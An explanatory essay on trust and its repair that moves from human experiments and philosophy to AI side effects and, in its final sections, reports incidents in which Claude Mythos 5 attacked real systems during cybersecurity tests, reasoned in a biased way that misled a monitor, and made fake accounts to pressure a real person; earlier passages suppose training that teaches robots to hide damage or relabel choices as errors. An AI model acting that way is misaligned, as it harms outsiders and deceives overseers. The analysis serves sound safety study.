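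In a second experiment with 444 students, a memo after the interview reported that the accountancy board had found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows the students' average willingness to hire her on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | What the students learned afterwards | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Nothing | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Did it deliberately | Nothing | 3.57 | 4.45 |
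| Did not know the rules | She was guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Did it deliberately | She was guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Did not know the rules | She was innocent | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it deliberately | She was innocent | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When no further evidence emerged, an apology restored trust somewhat better than a denial if the fault was incompetence, but a denial clearly worked better if the fault was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. People consider someone who hits one home run a home-run hitter even if he later strikes out, because a bad player could not have done it. They consider someone who embezzles once an embezzler even after years of honest work, because they think an honest person would never have done it. An apology admits the act and promises improvement. People believe the promise when the fault was incompetence, but when it was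 dishonesty the admission outweighs the promise.

Later research is generally consistent with this. Fuoli et al. write that experiments on trust between people have consistently found situations in which an apology loses more trust than a denial.

A false denial is risky because it may be discovered, even though these findings seem to favor lying. Kim and colleagues report that students who learned the candidate had deliberately falsified the return rated her integrity about equally low whether she had admitted it (2.63) or lied about it (2.72). But they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied, as the fourth row of the table shows.

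Neither reply restored trust completely. In a pilot study with other students, willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after the accusation of ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 after the accusation of dishonesty. The better reply in each case brought it back to about 4.5.

The experiments also differ from Joan's situation because the students had no history with the candidate and she had not harmed them. They were deciding whether to begin trusting someone under suspicion. Kim and colleagues did not test failures of benevolence, the third quality in Mayer and colleagues' model. When Ian clears the shelf, he is competent and truthful but lacks concern for Joan. An apology for this would probably face the same difficulty as one for dishonesty, since it would confirm that he knew what the letters meant to her, but these results do not establish that.

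### Whether every breach is a broken promise

Someone who thinks trust is always about honesty could object that Ian did deceive Joan in a way. By agreeing to look after the house, he implied he would not throw out things she valued. When he threw them out, he broke an unspoken promise and made his assurance false.

Even if there was such a promise, Ian may have broken it without deceiving her about his intentions. A promise is a lie only if the person making it does not mean to keep it. Ian may have been sincere when he took the keys and thought of using the shelf only two weeks later.

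It is hard to say what a trusted person has promised. Baier describes letting a municipal plumber into her basement to clear the drains. If he planted explosives there out of a private grudge, she would not sue him for breach of contract. She had no contract with him, and it would not have occurred to her to ask for a clause about explosives. Contracts and promises are useful because they make explicit what each side expects, whereas trust covers things that neither side has thought of. Saying that the plumber implicitly promised not to blow her up, along with endless other things, adds nothing to the fact that he ought not to do it.

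The objection is weakest with strangers. Baier imagines walking into a lonely part of a library after judging that the few people there look harmless. One of them seizes her from behind, frightens her, and explains that it was for her own good, to teach her to be more careful. The stranger has promised nothing and may be sincere. Baier would still feel wronged, because she had trusted the people there with her immediate peace and safety, and her long-term safety was none of their business. If a stranger had pushed her just as roughly out of the way of falling books, she would have been grateful.

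Suppose Joan takes her box of letters on a train and falls asleep with it on the seat beside her. The man opposite wants the seat for his lunch, so he drops the box into a bin on the platform. When she wakes, he tells her exactly what he did. He never agreed to look after anything, and he has not misled her. But she had slept because she took it for granted that the people around her would not take advantage of her being asleep, and he did.

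Describing the theft only as a violation of her property rights, as a defender of the objection might, leaves out her reliance on the man. He would have violated the same rights by stealing the box from a locked cupboard, but then she would have been relying on the lock. The defender would stretch the word "promise" too far by replying that everyone who boards a train tacitly promises to behave decently. People can decline to make a promise, but the man could not have escaped his duty by announcing that he promised nothing. He may have had a commitment, in Hawley's broad sense, to leave her things alone, which would explain why the word "betrayal" fits. But such a commitment is not a statement that his conduct could make false.

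Promises also depend on this other kind of trust. Baier argues that people could not have started exchanging promises with strangers unless they already had some trust in family, friends and those they bartered with. Infants trust their parents before they can understand a promise.

### What candour can restore

Ian's honesty about the letters still matters. If he tells Joan before the rubbish lorry comes, she may get them back, and even if he tells her later, she at least knows what happened and need not wonder what else is missing. When we give people wide discretion, we usually cannot check how they used it, so Baier counts not misleading us about that as part of what we trust them to do.

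Trust can also recover more fully when it was broken without deception. In a laboratory study, *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) found that people who had been treated untrustworthily could trust the other person again after a consistent series of trustworthy actions. When the other person had done the same things and also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same good conduct. According to *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, people who think that moral character can change are more likely to trust someone again after an apology and trustworthy behaviour.

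But telling the truth mainly restores Joan's confidence in what Ian tells her. If he made an honest mistake, that may be all she needs, since she had no reason to doubt his concern for her. If he was thoughtless, she also needs to see him take more care. If he wanted the shelf, or thought he knew better than she did how she should grieve, a full, truthful explanation may lower her trust further, because she learns that he understood what he was doing. She could believe everything he says and still not leave him the keys. Phoning to ask her about the box beforehand would have protected her in a way that no confession could, because it would have left the decision with her.

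## Side effects of artificial agents and their cost in trust

Ian knew what Joan's letters meant to her when he threw them out to make room for his computer. A household robot told to clear the shelf might throw them out with no information about their importance, because its designers had never thought about letters. Computer scientists call this kind of damage a negative side effect. They have developed several ways to limit it, and a few have begun to measure how it affects people's trust.

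### Why the robot breaks the vase

The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room and is scored on how quickly it arrives. On the shortest path it will knock over a vase, and a safer path takes two seconds longer. Anything the score omits has no weight in the robot's choice, so it will break the vase to save two seconds, or even a tenth of a second. A more capable robot with the same score may do more damage, because a better planner finds more shortcuts.

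*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug on the way. The robot's designers gave it a model of the room that covered everything relevant to moving the box, which did not include the rug. They could add the rug, but they cannot list everything owners might mind, just as Joan could not have listed everything Ian should keep. They also design for homes they have never seen. A team from a country where people wear outdoor shoes indoors may not think of a rug as something to keep clean.

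By the betrayal test, the owner of the vase has no reason to feel betrayed by this robot, because its model contained no information that anything needed care. She may have a fair complaint against its makers, who sold it for use in homes and should have expected homes to contain breakable things.

### Charging the robot for what it changes

The basic remedy is to subtract a penalty for every change the robot makes to its surroundings:

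score = reward − weight × impact

Impact is a number that measures how much the robot has changed its surroundings. The penalty subtracted from the robot's reward is the impact multiplied by a weight that the designers choose. Suppose the fast route earns a reward of 10 but has an impact of 6 because it damages the vase, while the careful route earns 8 and changes nothing. Without a penalty, the robot takes the fast route. With a weight of 0.5, the fast route scores 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 and the careful route still scores 8, so the robot goes round the vase. Any weight above 1/3 has the same result. The designers do not have to specify vases, so the same penalty would also protect a lamp.

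But almost every errand changes something. A robot that fetches a cup of tea has to open a door and move a cup. Suppose these changes add 1 to the impact of both routes, and that staying put has an impact of 0.

| Weight | Fast route | Careful route | Staying put | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Goes round the vase |
| 10 | −60 | −2 | 0 | Nothing |

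At any weight above 8, the penalty for even the careful route exceeds its reward, so the robot does best by never leaving its corner. In this example the designers can choose any weight between 1/3 and 8. The range is much narrower if the task itself requires large changes. If the robot has to clear out a garage, which adds 20 to the impact of both routes instead of 1, it will stay in its corner at any weight above 0.4.

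Deciding what counts as a change is also hard. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that such a penalty may discourage good side effects as well as bad ones, and that the robot's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline it compares the room to. If the baseline is the room as it was when the robot set out, a cup the owner has since put down counts as a change, and the robot can improve its score by taking it away.

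Other researchers have tried to measure impact in ways closer to what people care about. Turner and colleagues penalise actions that change the robot's ability to achieve various other aims. A robot that has pushed a vase aside can still push it back, but it cannot repair a broken one, so the penalty for breaking it is larger. Shah and colleagues have the robot infer people's preferences from the state of the room before it starts. If a fragile vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been careful to walk round it.

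In a method by Zhang and colleagues, the robot first treats everything it is unsure about as off limits. It goes ahead if it can still do its task, and otherwise asks a person which of these things it may alter. Ian should have done the same with the box. Of all these methods, this one comes closest to respecting the limits of what someone has entrusted to the robot. However, it works only if the robot knows what it is unsure about, so a robot that mistakes old letters for waste paper will not ask about them.

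Saisubramanian and colleagues' own method puts the task first but lets the robot do it somewhat less well to avoid damage. If the quickest route takes 10 minutes and the user allows 5 more, the robot chooses the least harmful route that takes no more than 15. Once in the home, it can learn what counts as harm from people's corrections or by trying things out. This method avoids the problem of the robot that does nothing, but the robot will break the vase if the only safe route takes 16 minutes. The method is meant for damage that people would rather avoid but can tolerate.

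They also suggest that people could rearrange the surroundings, for example by rolling up the rug, which can prevent even damage the robot could not avoid. An owner who puts her vase in a cupboard before switching on the robot has protected the vase well, but she is relying on the cupboard and is no readier to trust the robot than before.

### False beliefs that nobody intended

A robot can also do harm by changing what people know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) calls such changes epistemic side effects when they are not part of an agent's stated objective. Someone who eats the cake in the fridge without telling anyone leaves the rest of the household falsely believing that there is cake for dinner. A robot that tidies things away can leave their owner not knowing where they are. Even a true belief can be a harmful side effect, as when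 a robot gives away a surprise party.

Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where every action meant losing a point. A robot cooked a meal and left, and then a person came in who had not seen what it did and could not see inside closed cupboards. A robot scored only on its own task put the dishes away in the wrong cupboard because that was quicker. A person who needed them lost 7 points searching, and one who would look in only one cupboard never found them. In another test, a sign warned that the floor was wet. The robot would have lost 2 points by going around the sign, but it took the quickest path and knocked the sign over, so the person assumed the floor was dry, slipped and lost 10 points.

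Their solution adds to the robot's reward a share of what the person can expect to achieve afterwards, given what she has been able to see. The robot then gave up 4 points to put everything back where the person would look for it, and it went round the sign. They also tested a robot that considered the person's interests but assumed she could see everything. It still knocked the sign over, because someone who could see the water would not have needed a sign. To protect a person, a robot therefore has to consider what she knows as well as her interests.

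The experiments were simple, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand. Their method also penalises the robot for the person's false belief only if that belief leads her to do worse, although people often mind having a false belief about their own home even when it does no harm.

Epistemic side effects border on deception. In both cases a person ends up with a false belief, and only the agent's aim differs. Suppose the robot has broken the vase and pushes the pieces under the sofa. The owner comes home to a clean floor and assumes that her husband has moved the vase to another room. If the robot pushed the pieces there because it was the nearest place out of the way, her false belief is a side effect. If it did so because complaints lower its score, it has deceived her, since the action was meant to keep her from finding out. Using the sofa only when nobody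 is watching suggests that the robot is deceiving her.

Training can turn the side effect into deception. Suppose a company improves its robots by rewarding those whose owners complain least. Some robots happen to push broken things under the furniture, so their owners complain less. Training will then favour hiding the pieces, although no designer wanted that.

In an intermediate case, the robot can foresee the false belief, gains nothing from it and does nothing to prevent it. This is not deception, because deception has to be intentional, and someone can foresee a harm without intending it. But it can still break trust, because people expect to be told such things. The visitor expected the passer-by to tell her if he did not know the way, and the owner of a robot that can talk may reasonably expect it to mention the vase.

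### What users say about side effects

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports an early survey of how people react to such effects. The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and invited 300 of them to answer questions about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. They received 183 valid responses about each. The side effects were not meant to be dangerous. The vacuum cleaner sprayed water on the wall while it cleaned the floor. The car drove fast over potholes, which made the ride bumpy, or braked sharply at stop signs.

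People's tolerance for side effects varied and depended on how severe the effects were. They would generally tolerate mild to moderate ones but wanted the system to reduce them as much as possible. In the survey, people with high trust said the side effects made no difference to their trust, those with medium trust said it would suffer if the system did not adapt over time, and those with low trust did not believe the system was capable. The medium-trust answer makes sense, because an owner who forgives a wet wall the first time may not forgive it if the problem continues long after it should have been fixed.

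Most were also willing to help by giving feedback, marking out safe areas or rearranging the room. They generally accepted slower work in exchange for fewer side effects, especially from the car, perhaps because human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bad roads.

This is useful evidence about what customers want, but weak evidence about trust in the fuller sense. The respondents were judging a description, not reacting to water on their own walls. The question about trust mostly concerned whether the machine was capable, which is only one of Mayer and colleagues' three qualities. People can think a vacuum cleaner is badly designed without feeling that it has let them down.

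How much a failure reduces trust depends on more than how often it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people work through 14 images with an AI system that looked for security threats or for material harmful to children. The system raised at most one false alarm. People's trust depended on how serious the false alarm was and when it came, as well as on the system's accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging for a session to end with a success. These were mistakes in the task itself rather than side effects, but an owner's trust in her robot may likewise depend on how recently it broke a vase.

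### An error or a choice

Ian's four ways of losing the letters differed in what the loss revealed about him. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues tested whether people make a similar distinction when a robot exposes them to danger. The 44 participants were students, nearly all Dutch and aged 22 or 23 on average. Each played a scout on two military missions in a realistic computer game and had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. The area contained explosives, so a guide who could detect them led the way. Half the students had a human soldier as their guide, and the other half had a four-legged robot. A member of the research team secretly controlled the robot from the next room, while students with the human guide had met the person controlling him.

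On each mission, the guide first led the student safely round an explosive. Later, another exploded a few metres ahead of them without hurting anyone, and the guide explained what had happened. On one mission it said that it had failed to advise the student correctly, and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route, although this put the student in danger, because "we were losing time." Every student heard both explanations, and the order was reversed for half of the students.

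The students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it, and again after the explanation.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
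| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered the guide's ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, with ability falling the most. When the guide explained the explosion as an error, its benevolence rating recovered completely, from 3.1 to 3.8, and its integrity rating recovered almost completely. When it explained the explosion as a choice, its benevolence rating fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7, and its integrity rating hardly changed. Students also liked the guide less after it explained its choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

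The guide put the mission, not its own interests, ahead of the student's safety, and the student's own orders were to be quick. This makes its choice easier to defend than Ian's when he cleared the shelf. But it also differed from his choice between Joan's letters and her paintings when the pipe burst, because he was trying to save what he could for her, while the guide risked the student for the sake of something else. The students seem to have concluded that it cared less about them than they had thought.

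Kox and colleagues expected a guide that admitted to missing an explosive to be rated less able than one that had made a deliberate decision, but ability ratings recovered about equally after both explanations. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor instead of the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The error explanation may also have helped because it admitted a failure and so sounded like an apology, while the choice explanation defended the guide's decision. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the cause of the explosion and how much from the tone of the explanation. A guide that said "I took a risk with your safety, and I was wrong to" might have regained more trust.

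Kox and colleagues found no difference in how people judged the human and robot guides. Earlier research had led them to expect that people would be harder on robots for errors and on humans for choices. The average benevolence rating was 2.7 for both guides after the choice explanation and 3.8 for both after the error explanation. That people cared why the robot had led them towards an explosive suggests they did not judge it only by performance, as they would a clock.

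The study was too small to establish that people judge a human and a robot alike. Only 22 students had each guide, and their ratings varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference of about 0.6 of a point in benevolence. Both guides were also figures on a screen, and students rated even the human one only 2.7 out of 5 for being humanlike, against 2.2 for the robot. Soldiers might have been more understanding about the choice, since they train to put the mission first. The students also had to follow the guide whatever they thought of it, so the experiment measured their opinions, but not whether they would have kept following or whether they felt betrayed. Since people program a robot's priorities, students who gave the robot a low rating for benevolence may have been partly judging its designers.

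The contrast between error and choice is better supported, because the same 44 people heard both explanations and their final benevolence ratings differed by 1.1 points. If the contrast holds more widely, a machine that truthfully says "I chose this" loses trust it could have kept by blaming a sensor. A company that trained its robots to keep people's trust might then train them to describe their choices as errors.

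Kox and colleagues suggest that the guide should have stated its priorities before the mission. It revealed only halfway through that the student's safety did not come first. Some students may have thought this dishonest, which would help explain why its perceived integrity did not recover. In an earlier study with a similar task, people lost less trust after bad advice if the machine had told them how certain it was. Stating priorities in advance might have a similar effect, and it would at least let people decide whether to follow such a guide.

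### Reckless agents that do not hide what they do

A language model can explain why a vase matters to its owner, so when an agent built on one causes harm, ignorance is less of an excuse than it is for the robot that breaks the vase. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected to the internet.

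The models' task did not involve harming outsiders, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the task. It also found that they never tried to hide evidence of what they had done. It described their behaviour as reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In one incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. In another, the model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns from earlier points in the same test.

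The testers did not tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack, just as Joan never told Ian to keep the letters. A trustee who has not been told has to look for cues, and the models had plenty. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model that had recognised the real company went ahead much less often. Stating the limits therefore helps, at least where people can foresee them.

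The most serious incident involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which caused harm while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements at face value, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence but not given the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model admitted more readily that it might do real harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it resembles how a person who badly wants to finish a job finds reasons to think nobody will mind.

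This makes it harder to call the agent honest. It did not hide its actions, but its statements about its beliefs predicted its behavior poorly. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its reasoning even led one of Anthropic's automatic monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that relies on an agent's own account of the situation can therefore be misled even if the agent does not intend to mislead it.

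Reckless agents sometimes deceive people too. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a separate case from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real person who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in scenarios where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This is much closer to Ian clearing the shelf than to the robot and the vase, although it is still disputed whether a model can care about anyone in the way Ian failed to care about Joan.

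If an agent were reckless but completely candid, its user could believe everything it reported and would learn of any damage in time to repair what could be repaired. This candour helps a good deal when the agent is drafting a letter, since the user can correct a bad draft. It helps much less when the agent can delete the only copy of something, because the report comes after the loss. It helps outsiders least. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not asked them to do anything and were not expecting a report. Like Joan asleep on the train, they were relying on strangers to leave their things alone.

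Recklessness also matters more in a machine than in a house-sitter, because many people use the same model. If Ian does something reckless once in a hundred thousand errands, Joan will probably never find out. A model that is reckless at the same rate and carries out a million tasks a day will cause about ten incidents daily, even though each user had good reason to think it safe.

Later models seem to be more careful. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because it comes from a simulation, and because in a related test the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Until there is better evidence about how such agents behave when their actions have real consequences, a user has more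 reason to believe an agent's report of what it did than to give it access to things that can't be replaced.
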